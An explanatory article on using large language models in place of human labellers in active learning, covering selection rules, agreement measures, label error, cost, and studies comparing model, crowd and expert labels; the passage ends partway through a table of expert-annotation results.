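# Language models as labellers in active learning: how their errors accumulate and when their labels can replace human ones

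## How active learning works and what changes when a language model supplies the labels

Active learning is a way to train a machine-learning model on few labelled examples by choosing which examples to label. A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "spam" for an email or "hostile" for a comment. Ordinary supervised training starts with examples that people have already labelled, often a random sample. In active learning, the model trains in rounds. Before each round, a formula selects the unlabelled examples that are expected to improve the model most, and someone labels only those.

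Active learning exists because labelling data can take a great deal of work. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, reported that marking up speech sound by sound can take 400 times as long as the recording, and that labelling genes and diseases in biomedical text often requires biologists with doctorates. Since about 2023, researchers have tried giving the job to large language models, which can label a short text for a fraction of a cent. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed people who work on language processing and found that they expect both labelling and active learning to stay relevant, though it is much less settled whether a person still has to do the labelling.

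### The loop

Most of this work is pool-based, meaning it starts from a large pool of unlabelled examples. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, ran a typical active learning loop to find hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments on political parties' accounts.

1. A labeller (papers also say "oracle" or "annotator") labels a small seed set. Hakimi and colleagues used 30 comments, five from each of six parties.
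2. The student, which is the model that the whole exercise is meant to produce, trains on the seed set.
3. The student predicts a label for every example in the pool, and a selection rule (an "acquisition function" in many papers) turns each prediction into a score.
4. The program takes the highest-scoring batch, here 50 comments.
5. The labeller labels the batch, which moves from the pool to the training set.
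6. The student retrains, in this case from scratch, and the loop returns to step 3.

The loop stopped after ten rounds, with 530 labels. Other loops stop when the money runs out or when the student no longer improves. Hakimi and colleagues had collected all the labels beforehand and revealed each one only when the loop selected its example. This common shortcut lets researchers rerun the same loop many times.

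Settles illustrated the gain from selecting which points to label with 400 invented points in two neighbouring clusters. A simple classifier got 70% of the remaining points right with 30 randomly chosen labels and 90% with 30 selected ones. Most of the randomly chosen points were deep inside a cluster, so labelling them did little to locate the border. The gap after 30 labels was smaller on real posts about baseball and hockey, at 81% for selected labels and 73% for random ones. However, Hakimi and colleagues found no selection rule that reliably beat random choice, though a language model had already filtered their pool for comments about immigration, which left less room for selection to help.

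### How a selection rule scores an example

The commonest rules measure the student's uncertainty. Write P(y | x) for the probability that the student gives to label y for example x, and ŷ for the label it finds most probable. The least-confidence rule picks the example with the highest value of

1 − P(ŷ | x)

and the maximum-entropy rule picks the one with the highest value of

−Σ P(y | x) log P(y | x)

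where the sum runs over all possible labels. Entropy is zero when the student puts all its probability on one label and greatest when it spreads the probability evenly.

Suppose a student sorts customer emails into complaints, questions and praise, and two emails remain in the pool:

| | Complaint | Question | Praise | Least confidence | Entropy (base-2 logs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.23 |
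| Email B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.37 |

For email A the entropy is 0.50 × 1 + 0.45 × 1.15 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 1.23; for email B it is 0.60 × 0.74 + 2 × (0.20 × 2.32) = 1.37. If the budget allows one more label, least confidence selects email A, because the student's top guess has a lower probability. Maximum entropy selects email B, because the student gives all three labels a substantial probability. When there are only two possible labels, both rules choose the example whose probability is nearest one half.

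Diversity-based rules instead select examples that differ from each other and from those already in the training set, so that a batch of 50 does not consist of 50 versions of one hard case.

### Putting a language model in the labeller's place

At step 5, a program sends each selected example to the language model in a prompt and stores the reply as the label. The rest of the loop can stay the same.

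The prompt begins with instructions, which can be the same ones people get. Hakimi and colleagues reused their human guidelines word for word. Worked examples often follow. *LLMaAA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), an early system of this kind, stored 100 human-labelled examples and added the ones most similar to each new text to the prompt. It also spelled out label names that a model could misread, such as "per:parents", which leaves unclear who is whose parent. The prompt ends with a fixed set of permitted answers. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends structured output, a setting that forces the reply into a given format, such as one whole number from 0 to 2. Without it, the program has to interpret differently worded replies, such as "two" and "this conversation scores a 2".

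The wording of a prompt can change the labels substantially. Of the 5,000 comments that people also labelled, 22.8% were hostile according to the human labels. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 marked 40.0% as hostile under a prompt that asked one question and defined hostility rather broadly. It marked 28.1% when Hakimi and colleagues split the task into two questions (does the comment refer to immigrants or immigration, and does it portray them negatively?) and counted a comment as hostile only if both answers were yes. People also had trouble with the single question. In a pilot, ten crowd workers who answered it agreed only slightly more often than chance.

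The larger change is in price, since a human label in this project cost about 8 cents and a GPT-5.2 label about a tenth of a cent. This weakens the original reason for selecting examples, but the reason still holds where running the model is itself the expense. *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026), for example, uses active learning to limit calls to a large model that judges the relevance of search results. Language models can also take over other steps. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such methods, describes loops in which the model labels the seed set, chooses the examples or writes new ones.

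Zhang and colleagues give three reasons to train a student model even when the language model can do the task itself: every request costs money, every request takes time, and using a hosted model means sending data to an outside company. The students in the TikTok study have between 110 and 278 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Qwen3.5, the downloadable model that served as a second labeller, has 122 billion, and needed 26 processor-hours on data-centre chips to label about 26,000 comments. Anyone who screens comments all day would rather use the large model once, to label training data, than run it on every new comment. Training a student only partly solves the privacy problem, because the examples selected for labelling still go to the outside company, even if the texts that the student later handles do not. Fang and colleagues point out that researchers can avoid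 the problem by running an open model on their own machines.

### Kinds of label and kinds of error

Expert labels come from people trained in the field, crowd labels from paid online workers, and model labels, which Zhang and colleagues call "silver", from a language model. A gold label is any human label that researchers treat as correct for training or evaluation, but its quality isn't guaranteed. In the TikTok study, the gold labels are majority votes among three or six crowd workers. To check the votes, an expert relabelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's answers and agreed with the crowd on 106 (88.3%).

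Raw agreement flatters labellers when one answer is common, because two people who mostly answer "not hostile" will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both labellers had answered at random, each using the labels at their usual rates. The expert marked 36 of the 120 comments as hostile and the crowd marked 38. By chance, both would say "hostile" on 0.300 × 0.317 = 0.095 of the comments and "not hostile" on 0.700 × 0.683 = 0.478, so p_e is 0.573 and kappa is (0.883 − 0.573) / (1 − 0.573) = 0.73. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Pairs of individual crowd workers averaged only 0.47, so a single crowd label is much less reliable than a majority vote.

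Kappa counts disagreements without regard to their pattern, which matters a great deal when training a student model. Fang and colleagues distinguish random error, which comes from ambiguous texts or inconsistent judgment and pushes the labels in no particular direction, from systematic error, which recurs predictably on certain kinds of example. The expert's 120 comments show systematic error. Qwen3.5 disagreed with the expert on 29 of them, and in 26 of those cases it labelled the comment hostile when the expert did not. Because most of the comments were harmless, errors unrelated to content would also have leaned this way, but only by roughly 20 to 9. The expert's notes suggest that Qwen3.5 tended to assume comments were about immigrants when they did not clearly mention them, and to mistake criticism of immigration policy for hostility to people.

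A student with enough data can average out the labeller's random errors, but not its systematic ones. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) makes this point formally by splitting the student's error into a part due to limited data and a part due to the labeller's distortion. Extra model labels shrink only the first part. In an active learning loop, each round's student also helps choose the next batch, so an early distortion can affect later batches.

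Systematic errors can at least sometimes be found and fixed. When Fang and colleagues had a model score how specific students' study goals were, its score was one point above the expert's in seven of ten cases and matched it in the other three. The model had apparently scored the goals on measurability as well as specificity. Revising the prompt raised agreement from 0.22 to 0.89 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa.

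### Three things "can stand in" may mean

A claim that language models can replace human labellers may mean one of three things, any of which can be true without the others: that their labels agree with human ones, that a student model trained on their labels performs as well as one trained on human labels, or that the two students make the same kinds of mistakes.

Agreement between labels is the easiest to check because it requires only a set of gold labels and a measure such as kappa, without a student model. Fang and colleagues advise researchers to decide what level of agreement they need before they start.

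Comparing students takes a measure of performance, usually F1. Precision is the share of the student's positive answers that are right, recall is the share of true positives that it finds, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which is low if either one is low. (Macro-F1 averages the F1 of each class, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one.) On a standard English test of finding names in text, Zhang and colleagues' language model scored 79.2% precision and 83.6% recall when it answered directly, for an F1 of 81.3. A student that learned from 500 of the model's labels, selected by least confidence, with 100 human labels to help weight them, reached 82.8. So a student can outdo its labeller.

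A student model can also do well on labels that differ noticeably from human ones. GPT-5.2 disagreed with the gold label on about one TikTok comment in six. Yet when Hakimi and colleagues trained four student models on 3,800 labels from either GPT-5.2 or humans, one model did clearly better with GPT-5.2's labels (macro-F1 of 0.760 against 0.726), and the scores of the other three differed by at most 0.004. The human training labels may have been at some disadvantage because each came from a single crowd worker.

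Two students can have similar precision and still have learned different categories. In *LAUD*, Chou and Chou (2025) ran the same loop twice over 100,000 product names, once with a person as labeller and once with Google's Gemini, to train small models that recognise coffee and tea products. Precision for coffee was 98% with the person and 95% with Gemini, and for tea it was 95% and 93%. But the person's student found 4,249 coffee products and Gemini's only 2,535, while for tea the person's student found 4,320 and Gemini's 8,434. Chou and Chou have no explanation for this difference, which precision could not reveal because it ignores the products a student misses. Their description also suggests that each labeller graded its own student, in which case there was no independent check on what Gemini counted as tea.

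The most demanding standard is that students trained on a model's labels make similar mistakes to students trained on human labels. In the TikTok study, students trained on human labels made on average 2.13 false alarms for every hostile comment they missed. The figure was 2.15 for students trained on GPT-5.2's labels for the whole pool and 3.23 for those trained on Qwen3.5's. Although the GPT-5.2 students had almost the same balance of errors as the human-taught students, they were more often confident when wrong. Between 11% and 30% of their errors came with more than 90% confidence, compared with 2% to 14% for the human-taught students. A moderation team that rechecks only the doubtful cases would therefore catch fewer of the GPT-5.2 students' errors. It is hard to say how much of this difference is due to the labeller, because the model-taught students also trained on six and a half times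 as many labels, which alone could make them more confident.

Researchers have reached four conclusions about who should label. Some let the language model do all the labelling inside the loop. Zhang and colleagues used a single model, while *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) pools the answers of several small ones. Others would keep expert labels for specialised fields, where Xia and colleagues warn that model labels are prone to error. Hakimi and colleagues' results favour dropping selection and labelling the entire pool by machine, with people still supplying the gold labels for evaluation. Others combine the two sources, as in *DALL* (2026), where a language model helps to correct labels and refine labelling rules under human oversight.

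## The case for letting the language model label

The case for having a language model do all the labelling starts with price. Each label costs a fraction of a cent and an active learning loop needs only a few hundred, so labelling a whole training set can cost less than a dollar. At that price, a student model that came close to one trained on human labels would often be good enough. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues went further, claiming that with their system LLMaAA the student can outperform the model that labelled its training data.

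### The price of a label

In FutureSearch's *Replacing human data labeling with LLMs in active learning*, an active learning loop that needed 200 labels cost $0.26, or about an eighth of a cent per label. The same page lists a price of 5 to 10 cents per simple task on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for online piecework. FutureSearch sells labelling by language models, so it has an interest in these numbers, but academic researchers report similar or lower prices. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight models classify tweets 963,151 times for about $152, or roughly a sixtieth of a cent per label.

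Pipal and colleagues cut costs by putting many tweets into one prompt, so that they paid for the instructions only once per batch. With 100 tweets per prompt, six of the eight models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and token costs fell by more than 80%. But with 250 or more, two small OpenAI models lost 27 to 36 points.

Selecting which examples to label can still save money at these prices if the pool is big enough. Steiner and Bizer (2026), in *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to decide whether records in different databases describe the same company, album or video game. After a filter kept only the most similar records as possible matches, up to 837,000 pairs remained, and labelling them all would have cost about $466. Their active learning loop selected 600 to 2,658 pairs for each combination of databases and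 cost $4.95 in total. Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in a paper published by the US Federal Reserve, used active learning for the same reason.

### LLMaAA's results

Zhang and colleagues tested LLMaAA on three datasets. Two involved finding names in text, such as those of people, places and organisations, one in Chinese and the other in English news. The third involved deciding how two people or things in a sentence are related, for instance as parent and child. For each dataset, the researchers set aside 100 gold examples and treated the training texts as an unlabelled pool. The 2023 version of ChatGPT labelled a random seed set of 50 examples and then nine selected batches of 50, 500 in all. The student was BERT, a small language model from 2018.

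| F1 | Chinese names | English names | Relations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT answering directly | 70.7 | 81.3 | 73.8 | 75.3 |
| Student, 100 gold labels only | 73.0 | 77.9 | 74.3 | 75.1 |
| Student, 500 ChatGPT labels, random selection | 70.2 | 79.2 | 76.4 | 75.3 |
| Student, 500 ChatGPT labels, least confidence | 74.0 | 82.8 | 80.8 | 79.2 |

The first three averages are almost identical. Training on 500 ChatGPT labels for randomly chosen texts worked no better than training on 100 gold labels, and the student did better only when the loop selected the texts. Selecting by uncertainty matched random selection with 30% to 40% as many labels. The relations result is the least certain of the three, because Zhang and colleagues trained each student only three times, and with random selection the relations score had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, more than the 4.4-point gain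 from selection.

Zhang and colleagues also had ChatGPT write the training examples itself, but these worked less well than real text with imperfect labels. Even 5,000 of them, written with gold examples as a guide, gave an average F1 of only 74.7. Without that guide, ChatGPT tended to write simple sentences that stated someone's parent or child outright and looked little like news text.

The choice of labeller mattered a great deal. On the Chinese dataset, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small version of GPT-3 and with GPT-4:

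| Labeller | Labeller's own F1 | Student's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-curie-001) | 29.5 | 56.6 |
| ChatGPT | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4 | 73.7 | 74.9 |

The student beat its labeller every time, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to errors that cancel out over many examples. But a student can beat a poor labeller and still do worse than it would have without the labeller's help. On this dataset, a student trained on the 100 gold labels alone scored 73.0. A student trained with GPT-3's labels scored 16 points lower, and one trained with GPT-4's labels scored about two points higher.

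### How LLMaAA reweights its training examples

Some of the 500 labels are wrong, so LLMaAA tries to reduce their influence by weighting each example during training. The method comes from *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018).

A simpler approach would be to distrust examples with a high loss, a number that measures how far the student's prediction is from the label. Ren and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the common practice of favouring high-loss examples in training. Mislabelled examples tend to have a high loss, but so do rare, correctly labelled examples, which a student often needs most. The conflict is especially awkward in active learning, because uncertainty-based selection deliberately collects examples that the student finds hard. Discarding those with a high loss could throw away much of the newly labelled data.

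Ren and colleagues instead use a small set of gold examples to judge the others. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The program draws a small batch of model-labelled examples and a small batch of gold examples.
2. For each model-labelled example i, it computes the gradient gᵢ, a list of numbers showing how fast the loss on that example rises as each of the student's parameters rises. Training lowers the loss by moving the parameters the opposite way.
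3. It gives each example a trial weight εᵢ and writes down where a step with those weights would take the student's parameters θ, with α as the step size: θ̂ = θ − α Σ εᵢgᵢ.
4. It works out how the average loss on the gold batch would change if εᵢ rose slightly from zero. The answer is −α(gᵢ · g), where g is the average gradient of the gold examples and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If gᵢ · g is positive, learning from example i also improves the student's answers on the gold examples.
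5. It sets negative products to zero and scales the rest so that they add up to one: wᵢ = max(gᵢ · g, 0) / Σⱼ max(gⱼ · g, 0).
6. It returns to the original parameters and takes the real training step, with each example's loss multiplied by its weight.

Suppose a student has two parameters and the gold gradient is (2, 1). Three model-labelled examples have the gradients (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0). Their dot products with the gold gradient are 3, 1 and −2, so their weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The third example, which may be mislabelled, gets no weight because it would have made the student worse on the gold examples. The program computes new weights for every batch, so the same example may count in a later one.

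Ren and colleagues warn that the simpler approach, training directly on the gold examples, makes a network overfit such a small set, so that it learns those examples too closely and does badly on others. Their method takes about three times as long as ordinary training, which hardly matters for a small student and 500 examples. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes a later variant that learns a general rule for turning an example's loss into a weight, rather than using the gold set to determine each weight separately.

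In LLMaAA, reweighting improved the students on all three datasets, and it helped most on Chinese names and relations, where ChatGPT's labels were worse. It probably helps less with kinds of text missing from the gold set. In the simple networks that Ren and colleagues analyse, a gold example affects a training example's weight mainly when the network represents the two inputs similarly, and 100 gold examples can't resemble everything in a pool of thousands.

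### How much depends on the 100 gold examples

Zhang and colleagues also put the gold examples into the prompts for the two name-finding tasks, five with each new text. When they left these examples out, ChatGPT's F1 fell from 70.7 to 49.6 in Chinese and from 81.3 to 55.7 in English. Prompt design mattered much less for finding relations, where plain instructions gave an F1 of 70.9 and explaining each label raised it to 73.8.

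Name-finding probably needs examples because every dataset has its own conventions about what counts as a name. In one English news sentence, ChatGPT marked "April", "March" and "Thursday" as miscellaneous names, but the dataset does not label them that way. Newer models have similar trouble. In *Universal NER v2* (2026), a multilingual collection of texts with labelled names, people marked 682 names in one set of English texts and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini marked 1,262, apparently because the model often included general references to organisations. The best of the three models tested, Claude Sonnet 4, reached an average F1 of 0.497 against a human labeller, while human labellers reached 0.741 against each other. None of the three was the strongest model available, and the dataset's creators expect better prompts to help.

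Zhang and colleagues used the gold set a third time at the end of training, to choose the version of the student that scored best on it. They had already used the same 100 human-labelled examples to guide the labeller and weight its labels, so LLMaAA is better described as a way to get more out of human labels than as a way to do without them.

Those examples are therefore worth choosing well. *ALLabel* (2025) uses active learning to choose which examples people label. The most relevant of these are then included in a language model's prompt as it labels the remaining texts. On three datasets from specialised fields, having people label 5% to 10% of the data in this way worked about as well as having them label all of it.

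### Languages with little labelled text

Model labels would be most valuable where human labels are hardest to get. In *LLMs in the Loop*, Kholodna, Julka and colleagues (2024) tested them on finding names in African-language text. They first compared several language models on 50 sentences in each of five languages. GPT-4-Turbo's labels matched the human ones for 87% to 94% of words across the languages. Llama 2 70B, a downloadable model, matched less than 20% in four of the five, partly because it often skipped words and the researchers counted any sentence with skipped words as entirely wrong.

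They then ran the loop with GPT-4-Turbo. The student began with human labels for 5% of the dataset, and each round added the 5% of sentences it was least sure about. In Bambara, a language spoken mainly in Mali, a student trained on human labels for the entire dataset labelled 82% of the words in names correctly. With human labels in the loop, the student matched that score using 20% of the data and passed it after 30%. With GPT-4-Turbo's labels, it reached only 76% in five rounds. The researchers suggest that label quality may explain the difference, since only 84.5% of GPT-4-Turbo's labels matched the human ones. Results in isiZulu were similar.

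Human labels were clearly better here, so the argument for using the model is its lower cost. Kholodna and colleagues estimate that GPT-4-Turbo was 42 times cheaper than people for Bambara and 53 times cheaper for isiZulu. These ratios overstate the saving because they compare $16.50 for GPT-4-Turbo to label 30% of the data with the cost of three people each labelling all of it, about $700 for Bambara. Three people labelling the same 30% would have cost about $210, or 13 times as much as the model, and one person about $70. The model is still much cheaper, but a project that could afford $140 for human labels on 20% of the data would have got a better student.

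### Loops with no human training labels

For simpler tasks, the loop may need no gold examples in training. Zhang and Takada (2025), in *Applying LLMs to Active Learning*, had GPT-4o label everything, including the seed set, from a short task description. Their student was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, which took as input another model's numerical summary of each text.

| Task | GPT-4o labels | Student, selected texts | Student, random texts | GPT-4o answering directly |
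|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: positive or negative | 175 | 85.4% | 77.6% | 94.6% |
| News articles: four topics | 200 | 84.9% | 80.3% | 88.7% |
| Online comments: toxic or not | 145 | 86.4% | 80.0% | 91.8% |

When Zhang and Takada reran the loops with the datasets' human labels, accuracy was on average only half a percentage point higher. The largest gap for any task and selection rule was 1.7 points. The gain from selection was far larger, at 4.6 to 7.9 points, but these figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used accuracy on the test texts to choose both the best of four selection rules and the stopping point.

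FutureSearch found even less difference between labellers. Its task was to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, such as "film", "plant" and "athlete". In each of ten repeats, the company ran the loop once with human labels and once with labels from a small language model. The model agreed with the human labels 96.1% of the time, and its students averaged 80.7% accuracy, against 80.6% for students trained on human labels. The test was easy, however. FutureSearch notes that the categories are well separated and that a neural network might tolerate wrong labels less well than its simple classifier. Even the students trained on human labels got almost one entry in five wrong, so their accuracy is also not a sensitive measure of the effect of a few bad labels.

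Steiner and Bizer's record-matching study is a closer test of what a recent model can do. GPT-5.2 labelled about 100 seed pairs for each combination of databases, and the loop then repeatedly selected for labelling the 100 pairs on which several classifiers disagreed most. Matching programs trained on these labels reached an average F1 of 0.937 on human-labelled test pairs, compared with 0.916 for programs trained on labels by students on a master's course in data integration. Almost all of the advantage came from one of the six combinations, two video game databases, where F1 was 0.979 with GPT-5.2's labels and 0.839 with the students'. Across the other five, the averages were 0.929 and 0.931 respectively.

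Steiner and Bizer suggest that the human labels for the video games may have contained errors, or that active learning may have found more useful pairs than the people did. Because the two training sets contained different pairs, we can't separate the effect of label quality from the effect of how well the pairs were chosen. In practice, though, about $5 of model labels did at least as well as 5,720 human labels, which Steiner and Bizer estimate took half a minute each, or nearly 48 hours in all.

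Students trained on a language model's labels do not always match those trained on human labels, even on short texts. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), which did not use active learning, four student models scored 2.9 to 3.3 points higher in F1 when trained on 1,497 human labels than when trained on 1,497 language-model labels. Using all 11,451 language-model labels narrowed the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. Those labels cost less than 70 cents in total, so someone on a small budget might reasonably accept the lower score.

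### Students that stay below their labellers

The student in LLMaAA outperformed its labeller, but this has not held up as a general rule. Zhang and Takada's students were 4 to 9 points less accurate than GPT-4o, their labeller. FutureSearch's students got 80.7% of entries right, while their labeller matched the human labels on 96.1% of the texts that the loop had selected for their difficulty. In *LLM-as-an-Annotator*, Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues (2026) trained small models to extract detailed opinions from restaurant reviews, and these scored slightly below a much larger model, Gemma-3-27B.

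LLMaAA's own results support the same conclusion, since the student's lead over its labeller shrank from 27 points with GPT-3 to about one with GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues expected this. A small student's performance has a limit, and once the labeller exceeds that limit, no set of labels will put the student ahead.

A student model that is less accurate than its teacher can still be worth using because it takes much less money or energy to run. Zhang and Takada spent $0.20 on labels for the film reviews, whereas classifying the 2,000 test reviews directly with GPT-4o cost $3.23. The saving grows with each further review. In *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries*, a small model learns to imitate DeepSeek V3's judgments of which documents answer a search query. At each step, DeepSeek scores the document on which the small model and an ordinary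 keyword search disagree most. On 50 long queries, this approach used 3.3% as much energy as ranking with DeepSeek directly. An average of 46% of the small model's top ten documents were relevant, compared with 53% of DeepSeek's.

### The tasks these results cover

The evidence comes mostly from tasks like finding names, classifying short texts by topic or tone, and matching records. These tasks usually have few possible answers, and a general reader could learn to do them from a page of instructions. Human labels had their clearest advantage in Bambara and isiZulu, which are scarce in most models' training data.

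Most of the datasets are also public and well known, so the language model may have been trained on them. Kholodna and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4-Turbo which dataset a sentence came from. It named the right dataset for 94% of the sentences from the English news dataset that LLMaAA used, but for only 4% of those from the African one. A model that can identify a dataset can't necessarily reproduce its labels, and LLMaAA's main experiments used an older model, but an unfamiliar dataset is still a fairer test. Steiner and Bizer give the same warning about their own results, and say that performance on a company's private data remains an open question.

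Chou and Chou come closest to answering this question, in a study of product names from commercial transaction records. Student models trained on Gemini's labels and on a person's labels had similar precision but found very different numbers of products.

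## The case for expert labels in specialised fields

Model labels have worked best on tasks that people can do without special training. Lawyers checking contracts, doctors reading patient notes and moderators enforcing one company's advertising policy need professional knowledge or the organisation's own rules to choose the right label. The argument for paying these experts is that a general language model is likely to make most of its mistakes on the examples that an active learning loop selects, and that the loop needs few enough labels for a project to afford them.

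Suppose a pool holds 1,000 contract clauses, 900 of them routine and 100 borderline, and a language model labels 99% of the routine clauses correctly but only 60% of the borderline ones. Its accuracy over the whole pool is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 95.1%. But a selection rule based on uncertainty will mostly pick borderline clauses, and the model will mislabel four in ten of those. Real models don't always behave like this. FutureSearch's labeller did well even on the entries that its loop had selected for their difficulty, but specialised fields may be different.

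### A small student against GPT-4

In *Human Still Wins over LLM*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2023) made an early case for expert labels. They used four public datasets and treated the existing labels as the experts' answers. The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions about biomedical texts, deciding whether a statement follows from a contract, spotting potentially unfair clauses in online terms of service, and writing questions about fairy tales for use in education.

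The student was T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters. In each round, the loop picked 16 more examples (by uncertainty, by diversity or at random), revealed their labels and trained the student on them. The researchers ran every version ten times. For comparison, they had the mid-2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer the test questions directly, with up to ten worked examples in the prompt, and kept each model's best result.

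The students soon overtook GPT-3.5, and after a few hundred labels they performed about as well as GPT-4 on most of the tasks. Their clearest advantage was on terms of service, where they eventually beat both GPT models. About 90% of the clauses in that test set are harmless, and until the 20th round, after roughly 300 labels, every student classified every clause as "none". The students that selected by uncertainty were the first to identify the unfair clauses. Selecting by uncertainty also worked best in biomedicine, but selecting for diversity did better on contracts, and random selection did better on fairy tales.

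This experiment bears only indirectly on who should do the labelling, because Lu and colleagues compared GPT's own answers with those of students trained on expert labels and never trained a student on GPT's labels. A direct test would train the same T5 student twice on the same selected examples, once with the experts' labels and once with GPT-4's. A labeller's own score is a poor substitute for that test, since a student can score far higher than the weak labeller it learned from, as Zhang and colleagues' student did with GPT-3. The GPT models also saw at most ten worked examples, while the students saw hundreds, so some of the students' advantage may have come from familiarity with the dataset rather than from professional knowledge.

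GPT-4 did unusually well on the biomedical and contract questions, but Lu and colleagues suspect that its training data included those datasets. They recommend using a language model's predictions to warm up the student model and keeping experts for tasks that depend on specialised knowledge.

### Google's experiment with unsafe ads

Google's advertising division reports a much larger saving, in a setting where the rules are the company's own. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a loop for detecting ads that break a policy, such as a ban on clickbait. A language model does the first, rough labelling, and experts label only the ads that it seems to confuse:

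1. A language model reads a description of the policy and labels a large set of ads as clickbait or harmless. Fewer than 1% of real ads are clickbait, and at this stage the model misses many of them.
2. A program groups similar ads into clusters, separately for the ads labelled clickbait and the ads labelled harmless.
3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a harmless one, the program finds pairs of ads that are very similar but have opposite labels. If there are too many pairs for the experts to review, it favours those that cover more of the pool.
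4. Experts label these ads. A random part of their labels goes to evaluation, and the rest goes to fine-tuning the model, which means training it further.
5. The cycle repeats with the fine-tuned model until it agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or until it stops improving.

Krause and Chang tried this on two tasks with two small versions of Google's Gemini, which had 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained the same models on about 100,000 crowd labels per task. The loop used only about 400 expert labels for training on the easier task and 250 on the harder one. All the figures below are Cohen's kappa:

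| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd labels with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Smaller model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Larger model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Larger model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The larger model did far better with a few hundred expert labels than with 100,000 crowd labels. The smaller model did almost no better with the expert labels, but it needed only a tiny fraction of the data. Neither model agreed with the experts nearly as well as the experts agreed with each other.

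The experts' contribution to the larger model's improvement is hard to separate from other effects, because selection, label quality and class balance all changed at once. The expert set consisted of easily confused ads, its labels were more accurate, and about 40% of its ads broke the policy, compared with about 5% of the crowd set. Better balance alone could have helped a good deal, since the terms-of-service students predicted "none" for 20 rounds. The evaluation ads also came from the same selection process as the expert training set, so the fine-tuned models were tested on the kind of ad they had trained on.

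Krause and Chang don't report any experiment in which Google had crowd workers label the same confusing ads, which would have isolated the experts' contribution. They also don't report having a strong language model label those ads, which would have tested whether it could replace the experts. Their baseline was crowd labels, so the results don't show that experts beat a good language model.

They add that, in their experience, labels need a pairwise kappa above 0.8 to outperform crowd labels reliably. They give no data for this threshold, and the experts on the harder task fell just short of it but still produced a clear gain. It is plausible, though, that a project relying on a few hundred labels needs very good ones, because one wrong label matters much more in a training set of 250 than in one of 100,000.

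### How many expert labels are enough

A few hundred labels are not always enough to train a small model well. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026) had models mark which of 17 kinds of symptom, such as tremor or trouble walking, were recorded in each of 100 hospital notes about patients with multiple sclerosis. They trained BioClinical ModernBERT, a small model already trained on medical text, on 80 labelled notes at a time and tested it on the other 20. Its average F1 was 0.174, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, given only written definitions of the symptoms, scored 0.801. Some symptoms appeared in about five of the 100 notes, so the small model had almost no examples of them to learn from. Hier and colleagues warn against treating its score as typical of such models.

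In grammatical analysis of African languages, by contrast, a program trained on expert labels outperformed language models. For *AfriSUD* (Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues, 2026), native speakers trained in grammatical analysis labelled sentences in nine languages. For each word, they recorded which other word it depends on and how the two are related, for instance that a noun is the subject of a verb. Stanza, a conventional program for analysing grammar, was trained on 70% of the sentences and then identified both the other word and the relationship correctly for 77.5% of words on average. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of five language models, did so for 59.2% with five example sentences in its prompt.

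In isiXhosa, Stanza scored 77.1% after training on only about 325 sentences, but every word has its own labels, so the training set contained more than 5,000 labelled words. The annotation was not especially expensive, at $750 per annotator. Like Lu and colleagues, though, Buzaaba and colleagues compared a language model's answers with those of a student model trained on expert labels, and did not train Stanza on Gemini's labels.

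### Newer models against experts

In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six models from 2024 and early 2025 the labelling guidelines for five specialised datasets. They compared the models' answers with labels that experts had agreed on, using 200 examples from each dataset. Two of the six were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

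| Task | Possible answers | Best ordinary model, answering directly | Best reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships in financial documents | 22 | 67.5% | 73.0% |
| Direction of US monetary policy | 3 | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Type of clause in a contract | 32 | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| Function of a passage in a court decision | 7 | 47.0% | 46.5% |
| Role of a passage in a Covid-19 abstract | 5 | 79.5% | 84.5% |

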